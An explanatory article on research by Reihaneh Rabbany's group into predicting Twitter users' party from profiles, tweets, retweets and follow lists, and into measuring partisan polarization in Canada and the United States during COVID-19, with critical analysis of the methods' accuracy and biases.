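# Reihaneh Rabbany's research on party prediction and political polarization on Twitter

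## Why the researchers needed to identify partisans, and how they labelled them

Party prediction is the task of inferring which political party a social media user supports from that user's profile, posts or connections. Reihaneh Rabbany, a computer scientist at McGill University in Montreal, has worked on it since about 2020 with the political scientists Jean-François Godbout and André Blais of the Université de Montréal and students including Kellin Pelrine, Anne Imouza and Zachary Yang. Most of their data come from Twitter (now X) in the United States and Canada. Their larger subject is partisan polarization, the separation between supporters of different parties. To measure the distance between two groups of users, they first have to decide who belongs to which group.

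Political scientists often study polarization by surveying people about how much they dislike or distrust the other side. Tweets don't come with survey answers, but they do show who retweets whom and which words people choose, so the team uses these to measure polarization. Polarization in this sense is narrower than mutual hostility, though the two may well go together.

### The team and its division of labour

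Rabbany came to the subject from network science. She heads McGill's Complex Data Lab and is a core member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. Her Mila profile, *Reihaneh Rabbany*, describes work on network science, data mining and machine learning. She and Godbout began working together in 2020, according to Brooks (2025) in *Reihaneh Rabbany, Mila*. The Canadian research organization CIFAR paid for the project through an AI Catalyst Grant titled "Being Politic Smart in the Age of Misinformation". Rabbany told Brooks that the grant brought the team together and funded its first two years.

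The Political Polarization team's web page, *Ebbs and flows of polarization during a political campaign*, lists Blais, Godbout and Rabbany as principal investigators and mentions a collection of over 400 million tweets. Supervision crossed the two disciplines, with Blais supervising Imouza, then a master's student in political science, and Rabbany co-supervising her. Godbout supervised Gabrielle Desrosiers-Brisebois, also in political science, while Rabbany supervised Pelrine, Yang and Sacha Lévy, an engineering undergraduate who focused on data collection.

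Yang, Imouza and colleagues (2024), in *Regional and Temporal Patterns of Partisan Polarization during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, first extracted every hashtag that appeared at least 100 times in the tweets they studied, which left 3,600 for Canada and 18,000 for the United States. Two political scientists reviewed the list by hand and kept the 631 that concerned lockdowns, masks, vaccines or conspiracy theories. They then judged samples of individual tweets, 400 per topic in each country, and read user profiles to assign parties. Language models trained on those judgements classified the tens of millions of tweets that were too many for the experts to read.

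Godbout had already worked on predicting legislators' party or ideology from their speeches. Diermeier, Godbout and colleagues (2012), in *Language and Ideology in Congress*, predicted the ideological positions of US senators with 92 percent accuracy. They used a support vector machine, an algorithm that finds the boundary that best separates labelled groups. European party groups were harder to predict. Høyland, Godbout and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Party Affiliations from European Parliament Debates*, trained the same kind of model on speeches from the 1999–2004 parliament and used it to sort members of the next one into six party groups. It classified 55 percent of them correctly, compared with 41 percent for assigning everyone to the largest group. It identified only seven of the 105 liberals. The liberals tended to sit between the two big groups and formed coalitions with both,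 so their speeches resembled those of their partners.

In those two results, as on Twitter, it is fairly easy to tell two opposed camps apart but harder to place people in the middle. A legislator's party is a matter of public record, but researchers have to establish an ordinary Twitter user's party.

### Some terms

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, in this case users into parties. It learns from training data, which are examples labelled with the correct answer. Researchers then run it on test data, which are other examples whose labels it isn't given, and its accuracy is the share it gets right. They keep the two sets separate because a classifier can do very well on examples it has already seen and badly on new ones.

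Much of the team's work uses RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019. It learned by filling in words masked out of a large body of text. It converts a tweet or profile into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in the smaller version), and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Researchers can fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples until it outputs a category such as "Republican" instead of a missing word.

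### What wrong labels do to a measurement

Earlier studies had no consistent standard for how accurate a party label has to be. *Party Prediction for Twitter* (Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues, 2023), the team's main paper on the subject, surveyed thirteen methods with reported accuracies between 66 and 97 percent. The bottom of that range reflects a cut-off, because papers reporting under 65 percent were listed in a separate table. Researchers had tested the methods on different users in different periods, sometimes only on politicians, so the figures are hard to compare. They nonetheless picked one method or another and drew conclusions about polarization.

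To find out what was at stake, the team ran a simulation with network modularity, a common measure of how cleanly a network divides into groups. Take a retweet graph, in which users are the nodes and a link joins two users when one has retweeted the other. In its standard form for a network with $m$ links, modularity is

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left[A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right]\delta(c_i, c_j)$$

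Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if users $i$ and $j$ share a link and 0 otherwise, $k_i$ is the number of links user $i$ has, and $\delta(c_i, c_j)$ is 1 if the two users have the same party label and 0 otherwise. The term $k_i k_j/2m$ is the expected number of links between them if all users kept their number of links but chose partners at random. So $Q$ is the share of links that stay within a party, minus the share expected by chance. With two parties whose users have the same total number of links, the share expected by chance is one half, so $Q$ is 0.4 if 90 percent of retweet links stay within a party and zero if half do.

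If one label in ten is wrong, at random, some links inside a party appear to cross the divide, and some crossing links appear to be internal. The apparent share of internal links falls from 90 to about 76 percent, and $Q$ falls from 0.4 to about 0.26. Measured polarization drops by more than a third even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

Pelrine and colleagues took a retweet graph of real users whom human annotators had labelled by party, randomly swapped a growing percentage of the labels, and recalculated modularity each time. At the lowest classifier accuracy reported in the literature, measured polarization was roughly half what it was at the highest. Two studies of the same users could therefore differ by a factor of two in the polarization they report only because they used different classifiers.

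The true effect may be larger than the halving in the simulation. In a big network with two balanced parties, reversing a random fraction $e$ of the labels multiplies modularity by about $(1-2e)^2$. That leaves 88 percent of the original value at 97 percent accuracy and 10 percent at 66 percent accuracy, a fall to about one ninth. The paper describes its procedure only as randomly swapping a percentage of the labels. A halving is about what one would expect if the selected users were given new labels at random, so that many got their own party back. If that is what happened, a classifier that is wrong about a third of users would reduce modularity more than the simulation suggests.

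Real labelling errors are also not random, and some have the opposite effect. A method that infers party from retweets will tend to mislabel a Democrat who mostly retweets Republicans. Her links to Republicans then count as links within the Republican party, which makes the two parties look further apart than they are. The simulation does not cover this case, but it does show, as the team intended, that a polarization figure means little unless readers know how accurate the labels are.

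### From 20 million users to 2,000 manual labels

For the United States, the team began by using Twitter's streaming service to collect around 1 percent of real-time tweets containing one of twelve election terms, such as "Biden", "MAGA" or "vote". The collection ran from 1 October 2020 to 28 February 2021 and produced about 350 million tweets from 20 million users.

From these, the researchers sampled 20,000 users whose profile description contained a party word. The Republican words were "conservative", "gop", "republican" and "trump", and the Democratic words were "liberal", "progressive", "democrat" and "biden". Because a 1 percent stream misses most of what any one person posts, the researchers went back to Twitter for each user's full record over the period. They obtained it for 14,112 people, who had posted 5.8 million tweets. About three quarters of those tweets were retweets, which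 helps explain why retweets feature so heavily in the later methods.

A second, smaller dataset covered 995 accounts of members of Congress and of presidential and vice-presidential candidates. Their parties were known, so the researchers did not need to label the accounts.

Party words alone were a poor guide to everyone else's affiliation. In an early draft of the paper, which Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues presented to the American Political Science Association in September 2022, the keyword labels matched human readings of the same profiles only around 70 percent of the time. One problem is that someone who writes "I hate Trump" has used a word from the Republican list.

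So two graduate students in political science, both of whom had studied US politics, read the profiles of 1,000 potential Republicans and 1,000 potential Democrats and assigned each a manual label. To check how far the two readers agreed, the team used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. The students reached 0.796. If chance agreement was near one half, as it would be with two parties of similar size, they gave the same answer for about 90 percent of profiles. That is good but hardly unanimous, considering that every one of these profiles contained a party word. The two annotators in the COVID-19 study did slightly worse, at 0.76 for American profiles and 0.74 for Canadian ones,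 where they had five parties to choose from.

A third political science student settled the disagreements. The team then dropped 70 profiles it could not classify, such as those of people who called themselves independent or apolitical, leaving about 1,930 manual labels. The annotators worked from the profile text, so a manual label records the side a person declares in public, not how they voted.

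Two thousand examples are few for training the larger models, so the team also used weak labels. It fine-tuned the large version of RoBERTa on part of the manually labelled profiles to make a "profile classifier", which predicts a user's party from their self-description. Its predictions matched the manual labels 96 percent of the time. The researchers ran it on the remaining users and accepted the output as slightly noisy training data. In a set of about 12,000 people, a 4 percent error rate means several hundred wrong labels. They kept the manual labels for testing and set aside about a third of the users with complete data before training the profile classifier. Errors in the weak labels could therefore make the later models less accurate, but could not easily inflate their test results.

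In the 2022 draft, the profile classifier scored only 87 percent on Republicans and 90.5 percent on Democrats. The researchers later added a third annotator and removed the unclear cases, so some of the improvement probably comes from cleaner labels rather than a better model.

The profile classifier works only for users who mention politics in their profiles. Its purpose was to label enough users to train other models, which use tweets, retweets or follower lists and can be applied to people who never mention a party in their description.

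### Who is missing from the sample

The procedure finds only people who state a side in their profiles. A user who argued about the election every day but whose profile mentioned only being a nurse and a Packers fan could not be selected. A profile such as "Republican for Biden" could not enter the manually labelled pool either, because the keyword step accepted only profiles with words from one list and none from the other. This excludes some of the people who would be hardest to classify and who matter most to the question of whether the parties overlap. Pelrine and colleagues acknowledge that independent and apolitical users are missing, and explain that reliable labels for them are harder to get.

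Another group had disappeared. Twitter gives no access to the tweets of suspended, deleted or private accounts, and by the time the team went back for the full records, thousands of the 20,000 had become unavailable. In April 2022 it counted the missing accounts by cause, using the parties it had inferred from their old profiles:

| Reason the account was unavailable | Republican | Democratic |
|---|---|---|
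| Suspended | 1,824 | 439 |
| Deleted | 1,857 | 543 |
| Private | 186 | 267 |

Republicans make up about three quarters of the total, although private accounts lean Democratic. The count does not show when users left, but the researchers suspect that many did so around the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, either by choice or in the wave of suspensions that included Donald Trump's.

The 14,112 remaining users are 7,757 Democrats and 6,355 Republicans, but Republicans would be in the majority if the missing accounts were added back. Researchers can correct this imbalance by reweighting the sample. The more serious problem is that reweighting can't recover what the suspended users wrote or whom they retweeted. If they were more combative than the Republicans who stayed, the gap between the parties in late 2020 may have been wider than it appears in these data.

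The team collected the public users' follower lists in May 2022, and in July and August it collected the lists of accounts those users followed. This was well over a year after the tweets, so some of those connections will have changed.

The group's later work deals with undeclared users differently. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) had a large language model label each user left, right or "unknown" from five recent posts. They checked 200 users by hand and judged the labels accurate. On X, accounts marked "unknown" produced about 35 percent of the image posts in the study. Presumably some of these users have no side, and others did not reveal theirs in the five posts.

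## How party is predicted from posts and networks

Pelrine and colleagues compared three kinds of data for predicting the party of users whose profiles don't mention politics: the text of a user's tweets; activity, such as retweets, mentions, quotes, hashtags and likes; and relations, meaning the accounts a user follows and is followed by. They tested four existing methods and 34 variants of their own, most of which run the same few algorithms on different data.

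### Text

The team fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict the party of a tweet's author. The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the researchers joined each user's tweets in time order and cut the result into chunks that fit. They trained the model on these chunks, giving each one its author's weak label. To classify a new user, they had the model predict a party for each of the user's chunks and took the majority prediction.

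Voting across a user's chunks helps because a single chunk may contain little that is partisan. RoBERTa-large matched the weak labels on 91.9 percent of chunks and the manual labels on 97.6 percent of users. The two tests used different labels, so the 5.7-point difference is not an exact measure of the gain from voting. If errors on different chunks were independent, a majority vote over five chunks would be right more than 99 percent of the time. But errors presumably cluster by user, because a Democrat who sounds like a Republican in one chunk probably does so in others.

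Two of the existing methods also use text. POLITICS, which Liu and colleagues released in 2022, is a version of RoBERTa with extra training on news articles labelled by ideology. An older method by Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues counts how often a user writes each of 352 political words and predicts the user's party from the counts.

### Activity

Label propagation starts from users with known labels and spreads those labels along the links of a network, without using what people write. In each round, every unlabelled account's score moves part of the way towards the average of its neighbours' scores.

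In a simple example, Ann and Ben are labelled Democrats and Cara has no label. All three have retweeted the same senator, whose account is also unlabelled, but not one another. Democrats start with a score of 1, Republicans with −1 and unlabelled accounts with 0. Scores move halfway in each round, the rate the team used.

The senator's neighbours, Ann, Ben and Cara, have an average score of 2/3, so in round one the senator's score moves halfway towards that, from 0 to 1/3. Cara's only neighbour is the senator, who was at 0 when the round began, so she stays at 0 and the method can't classify her yet. In round two, her score moves halfway towards the senator's 1/3 and reaches 1/6. She is classified as a Democrat because her score is now positive.

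The results on real retweet data followed the same pattern. One round classified 75.4 percent of test users correctly, two rounds classified 97.2 percent correctly, and further rounds did not improve accuracy. Ordinary users rarely retweet one another, but they often retweet the same prominent accounts, so most of them are two steps from a labelled user.

Another way to connect Cara to Ann and Ben is to change the graph. In the direct graph, the matrix $A$ has a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if user $j$ retweeted user $i$. With the order Ann, Ben, Cara, senator, the example becomes

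$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\1&1&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{T}A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Each off-diagonal entry of $A^{T}A$ is the number of accounts that two users have both retweeted. These entries define the links in the projected graph. Cara is now linked to Ann and Ben, and gets their label in a single round.

On retweets, one round on the projected graph was almost as accurate (96.6 percent) as two on the direct graph. On the accounts people follow, one round on the projected graph was only 70.1 percent accurate, compared with 96.5 percent for two on the direct graph. Popular accounts are a likely reason. Someone who follows a famous singer gets a projected link to every other fan, of either party, and these links can outweigh the informative ones. In the two-round version, the singer's own score averages out near zero, so it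 has little influence.

### Relations

The best-known method based on follow relations is one that the political scientist Pablo Barberá published in 2015. It places users and political "elites", such as politicians and media accounts, on the same left–right line and assumes that people tend to follow elites close to them. In its standard form, the probability that user $i$ follows elite $j$ is

$$P(y_{ij}=1)=\operatorname{logit}^{-1}\left(\alpha_j+\beta_i-\gamma(\theta_i-\phi_j)^2\right)$$

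Here $\theta_i$ is the user's position and $\phi_j$ is the elite's. $\alpha_j$ measures how popular the elite is, $\beta_i$ how inclined the user is to follow political accounts, and $\gamma$ how quickly distance reduces the chance of a follow. $\operatorname{logit}^{-1}$ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The method estimates the position that best explains whom a user follows and doesn't follow, so not following a very popular politician is also evidence of the user's position.

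Pelrine and colleagues used a version with the elites' positions already estimated. They counted anyone to the right of zero as a Republican. When they tried other cut-offs between −2 and 1, accuracy was highest at zero. The method can't place anyone who follows none of the elites.

### Graph neural networks

The team also tried graph neural networks, which learn an embedding for each user from that user's connections. A graph convolutional network mixes each user's embedding with those of the user's neighbours, and training adjusts the mixing so that the result predicts party. A graph attention network also learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

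On retweets, these reached 96.2 and 96.9 percent, slightly below label propagation. Combining data types barely helped. A convolutional network scored 96.7 percent using every type and 97.1 percent using only retweets and followed accounts. A more elaborate attention network that combined four kinds of activity averaged 90.9 percent, or 93.6 percent without one run that fell to 66. The fourth existing method, a graph network called TIMME, ran out of memory.

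### How the methods compare

To compare the methods fairly, the researchers tested them all on the same people. Of the manually labelled users, 655 had all the necessary data, which meant, among other things, that they followed at least one political elite. The researchers drew a random 40 percent of them as a test set, repeated this ten times and averaged the results. A second test also included users who lacked some types of data, so each method classified everyone it could.

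| Method | Data | Accuracy, same 655 users | Accuracy, wider test | Coverage | Users retrievable per 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLITICS, fine-tuned | Tweets | 97.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 343 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | Tweets | 97.6% | 95.4% | 100% | 343 |
| Label propagation | Retweets | 97.2% | 95.7% | 91.2% | 343 |
| Label propagation | Accounts followed | 96.5% | 94.8% | 93.8% | 14.5 |
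| Barberá's model | Accounts followed | 96.4% | 94.6% | 92.7% | 14.5 |
| Label propagation | Likes | 95.7% | 94.1% | 93.1% | 3.4 |
| Political word counts | Tweets | 92.4% | 84.7% | 100% | 343 |
| Label propagation | Mentions | 91.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% | 343 |

Tweets, retweets and follow lists all predict party well among people who declare a side. That result is more useful than the ranking of the top methods, which means little. Each test sample had about 262 people, so the gap between POLITICS and retweet propagation is one or two users.

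Published accuracy figures would have predicted this ranking poorly. POLITICS scored below 50 percent in its own paper, where it had to distinguish left, right and centre. Barberá's model scored 78 percent on a harder group, users matched to voter registration records.

### Cost and coverage

The leading methods perform so similarly that computing time matters more. One run of retweet propagation took about a second on a single graphics processor. The graph neural networks took 8 to 45 minutes on the same retweets, and the three fine-tuned text models took 6.5 to 15.5 hours.

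Collecting the data could take far longer, depending on the type. At the time, Twitter allowed 900 requests for tweets every 15 minutes but only 15 for follow lists, each covering a single user. At the rates in the table, downloading the tweets of all 14,112 users in the American dataset would take about ten hours, and downloading the lists of accounts they follow would take about ten days. Pelrine and colleagues concluded that party prediction doesn't need follow data, although researchers had commonly assumed it did. They recommended label propagation on retweets as the first method to try.

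The weakness of retweet propagation is that it lacks the data it needs for some users, 8.8 percent of them in the wider test. The smaller version of RoBERTa matched its 95.7 percent accuracy and could classify every user. Since retweets and text arrive in the same download, a study could use propagation first and a text model for the remaining users.

### Learning from politicians

Politicians' party affiliations are public, so a method that learned only from politicians would need no annotators. The team tested this by adding the accounts of members of Congress and candidates to the graph, training only on their labels, and predicting the party of ordinary users.

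This worked well with retweets, reaching 95.7 percent accuracy, compared with 97.9 percent after training on the public. Accuracy was 96.5 percent with followed accounts, but it fell to 67.8 percent with quotes and to 58.2 percent with mentions, the latter not much better than chance.

The likely reason is that people usually retweet politicians they agree with but often mention those they dislike. If the labels start from politicians, a Democrat who argues with Donald Trump every day gets a Republican label from him. If they start from ordinary users, the tone of a mention matters less. An account attacked mostly by Democrats gets a Democratic score, which is the right score to pass on to the next user who attacks it. Consistent with this, training on ordinary users gave 92 percent with mentions.

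Pelrine and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism for a smaller effect. When they combined politicians' labels with the public's, accuracy fell slightly with retweets, mentions and quotes, but not with the other types of data. They did not sort mentions into friendly and hostile ones, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

### Five parties in Canada

The Canadian test used tweets about the 2021 federal election. The possible parties were the Conservatives, Liberals, New Democrats, Greens and People's Party, but not the Bloc Québécois, which runs only in Quebec. The researchers had no follow lists, and because they did not retrieve users' full records, they had about ten tweets per user, compared with about 410 in the American data.

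Label propagation on retweets was 72.6 percent accurate. The team then combined retweets and mentions into one graph, which let it train on about 25 percent more labelled users, and accuracy rose to 76.0 percent. A graph attention network on the same graph reached 76.5 percent. These results are useful because labelling every user Conservative, the largest group, would be right only 38 percent of the time, but they are about 20 points below the American results.

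The researchers give three explanations: more parties to choose from, less data per user, and general differences between the two countries' politics. They tested only the first. When they grouped the parties into left (Liberal, NDP, Green) and right (Conservative, People's Party), label propagation's score rose from 76.0 to 87.2 percent. Nearly half of its errors were therefore between parties on the same side, such as labeling a New Democrat as a Liberal.

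Only a process of elimination supports the other two explanations for the remaining gap. The paper does not test how much of that gap comes from having few tweets per user. Rerunning the methods on the American data, cut to ten tweets per user, would have shown this.

### Language models that need no training data

The text methods above all need thousands of labelled users, but large language models can attempt the task from a written instruction alone. *Open, Closed, or Small Language Models for Text Classification?* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with a trained RoBERTa. The large models are now long out of date, but the study separates two easily confused tasks, reading a profile that contains a party word and judging someone's party from tweets alone.

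The scores are F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines the share of a party's supporters that a model correctly identifies and the share of its guesses for that party that are correct.

| Task and model | US election 2020 | Canada, COVID-19 | Canadian election 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles: Llama 2 (70B) | 96.3 | 92.5 | 85.2 |
| Profiles: GPT-4 | 97.6 | 95.1 | 89.4 |
| Profiles: RoBERTa | 97.3 | 91.2 | 95.2 |
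| Tweets alone: Llama 2 (70B) | 77.2 | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| Tweets alone: GPT-3.5 | 92.9 | 65.9 | 75.4 |
| Tweets alone: RoBERTa | 93.0 | 70.0 | 82.3 |

Every model predicted party easily from profiles. Predicting it from tweets alone was harder, especially in Canada, where RoBERTa scored highest. The researchers ran GPT-4 on tweets alone only for the Canadian COVID-19 data, where it scored 68.6.

To find out why, the team took 180 users from the 2021 election data whom only one of GPT-3.5 and RoBERTa had classified correctly. A political scientist who read their tweets without seeing the profiles could not name a party for 54 of them and matched the profile label for only 76. These judgements agreed moderately with GPT-3.5's answers (a Cohen's kappa of 0.33) and hardly at all with RoBERTa's (0.07), even though RoBERTa was right about more of the 180.

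Yu and colleagues infer that RoBERTa had learned patterns with little political meaning, such as one party's supporters happening to prefer a particular election hashtag. These patterns raise accuracy, but they may be useless by the next election.

Newer research has tested party prediction on ordinary users, though not on the team's own data. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and a small Llama 3.1 model on 3,511 Debate.org users who had stated their party. They also tested the models on about 2,000 Reddit users, whom they labelled by their standing in a conservative or a Democratic forum.

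GPT-4o reached an F1 of only 61 from a single non-political Reddit text. Taking a majority vote over only the texts where the model was most confident raised the score to 80, and the same method scored 83 on political texts. Scores on Debate.org were lower, at 69 for general texts and 75 for political ones. The method resembles RoBERTa's chunk vote, except that it leaves out the uninformative chunks. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may well do better.

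Some researchers already apply such methods to X with little new validation. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026) sorted 4,439 accounts into left, right and centre by averaging a text classifier's scores over their political posts, then cross-checked the result with a language model. Its reported accuracy for the inference approach, an F1 of 0.799 on "general texts", is identical to the GPT-4o result on Reddit, so the figure appears to be borrowed rather than measured on X.

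Network methods remain in use. *Bridging the Narrative Divide* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.83 for a graph convolutional network that classified X users during a US presidential election. The graph links users with similar posts, so the method does not depend on retweets.

### What X's prices and rules change

Pelrine and colleagues measured the time spent waiting for data, but X now charges money for access. The company has replaced flat-rate plans for its data interface with payment per item (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*).

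X's list price is half a US cent per post and one cent per entry in a follow list. The 5.8 million tweets in the American dataset would cost about $29,000, or $2 per user. The lists of followed accounts would cost up to $155,000, or $11 per user, less a discount for items fetched twice on the same day, so the case for using retweets rather than follow data still holds. Finding the users is now the larger problem, because the 350 million election tweets from which the team drew its sample would cost about $1.75 million.

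Prices like these favour methods that need only a few posts per person. Livernoche and colleagues gave their language model, a version of Llama, five posts per user, which would now cost two and a half cents for each user. They excluded retweets from their collection to limit spam, so they could not have used the propagation method their own group recommends.

X's rules are a further obstacle. Its *Restricted use cases* policy forbids developers from inferring or storing a user's political affiliation. The policy permits aggregate analysis as long as no personal data, including user IDs, is stored. A retweet graph records who retweeted whom, so propagation is hard to fit within that exception. Researchers could label posts with a text model and discard the names, but they would still be inferring affiliation. X also forbids using its content to fine-tune any "foundation or frontier model"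 except its own, Grok. It is unclear whether that covers a small 2019 model such as RoBERTa, but the restriction does not apply to researchers who only prompt an existing model.

In *Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform Analyses*, Ameen and Healey (2026) scored 1.3 million posts from Bluesky and Truth Social for partisanship, using only the text and the known leanings of the news sites the posts cite. They chose text because data on connections is not consistently available across platforms. Their method does not assign people to parties.

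Researchers' access to X's data may improve in Europe. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros, partly for infringements concerning researchers' access to public data, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X has since promised that eligible researchers will get this data for free and that its terms will no longer prohibit them from scraping it, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out, although its advisory board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient. The scheme is for research on risks in the European Union, so a Montreal team studying Canadian parties may not qualify.

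## How polarization is measured, and what was found in Canada

Once users have party labels, researchers can measure how far apart the parties are. Modularity measures this from the links between users. In its pandemic research, Rabbany's team used language instead, treating two parties as further apart the more differently their supporters wrote about the same subject.

The team first tried this in a 2021 study of more than 380 million posts from Twitter and Parler, a social network popular with Trump supporters, around the 2020 US presidential election. Polarization peaked around events such as the attack on the Capitol. Discussion of lockdowns and masks was more negative on Parler and more balanced on Twitter, and Parler users rarely mentioned vaccines. The conversations on the two platforms were largely unrelated. In the 2024 study, Yang and colleagues dropped Parler, added Canada and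 calculated separate results for each state and province.

### From tweets to a polarization score

Supporters of different parties would use somewhat different words even if they agreed on everything. To limit this problem, the researchers compared only what people wrote about one contentious topic at a time (lockdowns, masks or vaccines). They assume the remaining differences mostly reflect different views of the topic. This assumption is rough, because "masks work" and "masks don't work" express opposite opinions in almost the same words, and a language model may place them close together.

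The data run from 9 October 2020 to 4 January 2021 and contain 46.6 million Canadian and 12.5 million American tweets about COVID-19. The topic classifiers assigned at most 5.7 million of the Canadian tweets and 4.0 million of the American ones to the three topics, so the polarization scores use much less text than the full dataset contains.

The team also collected the tweets differently, using political and COVID-19 keywords for Canada but only election keywords for the United States. The American data therefore come from people who mentioned the pandemic while tweeting about the election, presumably a more partisan group. Yang and colleagues take the higher American scores as a sign of a more divided society, but the different keywords may explain part of the gap.

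To locate users, the researchers looked up the location in each profile with two mapping services and accepted the result if the two answers were within one degree of latitude and longitude. This placed 282,454 users in Canada and 757,601 in the United States. The number of users per region correlated closely with population (0.92 and 0.98).

The team then predicted which party users supported. Few Canadians name a party in their profile, and the profile classifier found only about 3,400 party supporters. The team used that classifier's output to train an "activity classifier", a small neural network that predicts party from the average embedding of a user's COVID-19 tweets. It needs at least five such tweets from a Canadian and ten from an American. It labelled about 493,000 more users in the Canadian data.

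In testing, the activity classifier chose the correct party out of five about 76 percent of the time, but it did badly on the smaller parties. It classified only 49 of 110 People's Party supporters correctly, labelling 59 as Conservatives, and got six of 25 Greens right. About two thirds of its mistakes were between parties on the same side, much as in the team's later test with retweets. The researchers therefore merged the five parties into the same two groups as in that test, a left and a right "party family", which raised accuracy to about 93 percent. They left out the Bloc Québécois because they had found few of its supporters while labelling profiles. Because the parties are merged, the study can't detect disputes within a family, such as one between Conservatives and the People's Party.

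Finally, the researchers averaged the embeddings of each user's tweets. This turns a user into a single point in a space of 768 dimensions, so someone who tweets a hundred times a day counts no more than someone who tweets once. They then calculated a polarization score from the distances between the points:

$$\text{polarization}=\frac{S_{\max}-S_w}{S_{\max}-S_{\min}}$$

$S_w$ is the sum of the distances between all pairs of users in the same party. If there are $m$ such pairs, $S_{\min}$ is the sum of the $m$ smallest distances between any two users, whatever their party, and $S_{\max}$ is the sum of the $m$ largest. The score is 1 when the same-party pairs are the closest pairs in the data and 0 when they are the most distant.

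Suppose four users sit on a line at 0, 1, 9 and 10. The six distances between them are 1, 1, 8, 9, 9 and 10. Splitting the users into two parties of two gives two same-party pairs, so $S_{\min}=1+1=2$ and $S_{\max}=9+10=19$. If the parties are {0, 1} and {9, 10}, then $S_w=2$ and the score is $(19-2)/(19-2)=1$. If they are {0, 9} and {1, 10}, then $S_w=18$ and the score is $1/17$, or about 0.06.

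The only other way to divide these users into equal parties, {0, 10} and {1, 9}, also scores 0.06. Assigning the parties at random would therefore give an average score of about 0.37, even though random parties are unrelated to users' positions. So a score above zero does not by itself show a partisan divide.

With many users, the score for random labels is higher still. In two large parties of equal size, about half of all pairs of users belong to the same party, so $S_{\min}$ is the sum of the smaller half of the distances and $S_{\max}$ is the sum of the larger half. Random labels put $S_w$ about midway between them, which gives a score of about 0.5. The paper describes 0 as no polarization, but two large parties whose supporters wrote in the same way would score about 0.5. Comparisons between days or regions can still be informative if this baseline stays roughly constant. Publishing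 the score for shuffled labels next to each result would have shown whether the baseline is roughly constant.

Calculating the score exactly takes too much memory for large groups, because 10,000 users form about 50 million pairs. The team instead estimated it from repeated random samples, starting with 1 percent of users and enlarging the samples until the results agreed closely. For groups of 10,000 users, the error was usually below 0.001.

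The labels are a bigger concern than the sampling. The activity classifier, which supplied about 99 percent of the Canadian party labels, works from averaged tweet embeddings, and the polarization score measures how well those labels separate averaged tweet embeddings. As with labels inferred from retweets, errors in these labels tend to make the two families look more distinct than they are. The team could estimate the size of this effect by recalculating the scores using only users whose profiles reveal a party. The American data includes about 170,000 such users, which should be enough.

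### Short peaks

Polarization in both countries jumped around from day to day, with sharp peaks that usually lasted only a few days. The researchers took the two highest peaks for each topic and looked for events that might explain them. These are the Canadian ones:

| Topic | Peak in 2020 | Event the researchers linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdowns | 17 October | Protest in Toronto against pandemic measures |
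| Lockdowns | 29 November | Protest in Calgary, reported the day before |
| Masks | 12 October | None found |
| Masks | 14 November | Canada's public health agency recommends masks |
| Vaccines | 20 December | Moderna's vaccine goes out in the United States |
| Vaccines | 23 December | Health Canada approves Moderna's vaccine |

The paper is inconsistent about the Calgary protest, with 29 October in its list of peaks and 29 November in its text.

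Some of this polarization in Canada concerned American politics. Polarization over masks also peaked in the United States on 14 November, when Americans were arguing about Joe Biden's proposal for mask mandates. Canadians on the right discussed the proposal too. On 20 December, Canadians on the left mostly retweeted news about Republican politicians getting the vaccine first, while those on the right shared a range of anti-vaccine posts.

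The links between the peaks and events are plausible but weakly supported, because the researchers looked for an event after finding each peak, and almost any day in late 2020 had some pandemic news. Their list of important dates, drawn up in advance, included the approval of the Pfizer vaccine on 9 December and Canada's first vaccinations on 14 December, but neither event produced one of the two highest vaccine peaks.

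Retweets may explain some peaks. The researchers appear to have kept them in the data, since they used each day's most retweeted posts to interpret the peaks. When thousands of people on one side share the same post, their average embeddings move closer together and the score goes up, even if nobody has changed their mind.

Over 88 days, lockdown polarization in Canada was lower when restrictions were tighter, with a correlation of −0.52. Both may have followed a trend over the three months, so the correlation doesn't show whether restrictions increased or reduced polarization.

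### Provinces and vaccination

Quebec had the highest overall polarization score of any province, but the score may be a poor guide to Quebec as a whole. The study used only English tweets, and most people in Quebec speak French, so the score covers anglophones and bilingual francophones, sorted into two party families that exclude the Bloc Québécois. A real divide would still not be surprising, because Quebec also had severe outbreaks, strict rules and large protests.

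According to the abstract, more conservative regions were more polarized in both countries. In Canada, Alberta scored higher than Ontario and British Columbia, but across all provinces and territories, polarization was not significantly linked to the conservative vote margin on any of the three topics. With only 13 regions, some with fewer than 100 users, the study could easily have missed a moderate link. In the United States, more Republican states were significantly more polarized on masks and vaccines, but not on lockdowns.

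Yang and colleagues measured how differently partisans in each US state wrote about vaccines in late 2020, when hardly anyone could get one. States with more of this polarization tended to have a smaller share of people fully vaccinated a year later. Across the 50 states and Washington DC, the correlation was −0.77, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.86 to −0.62.

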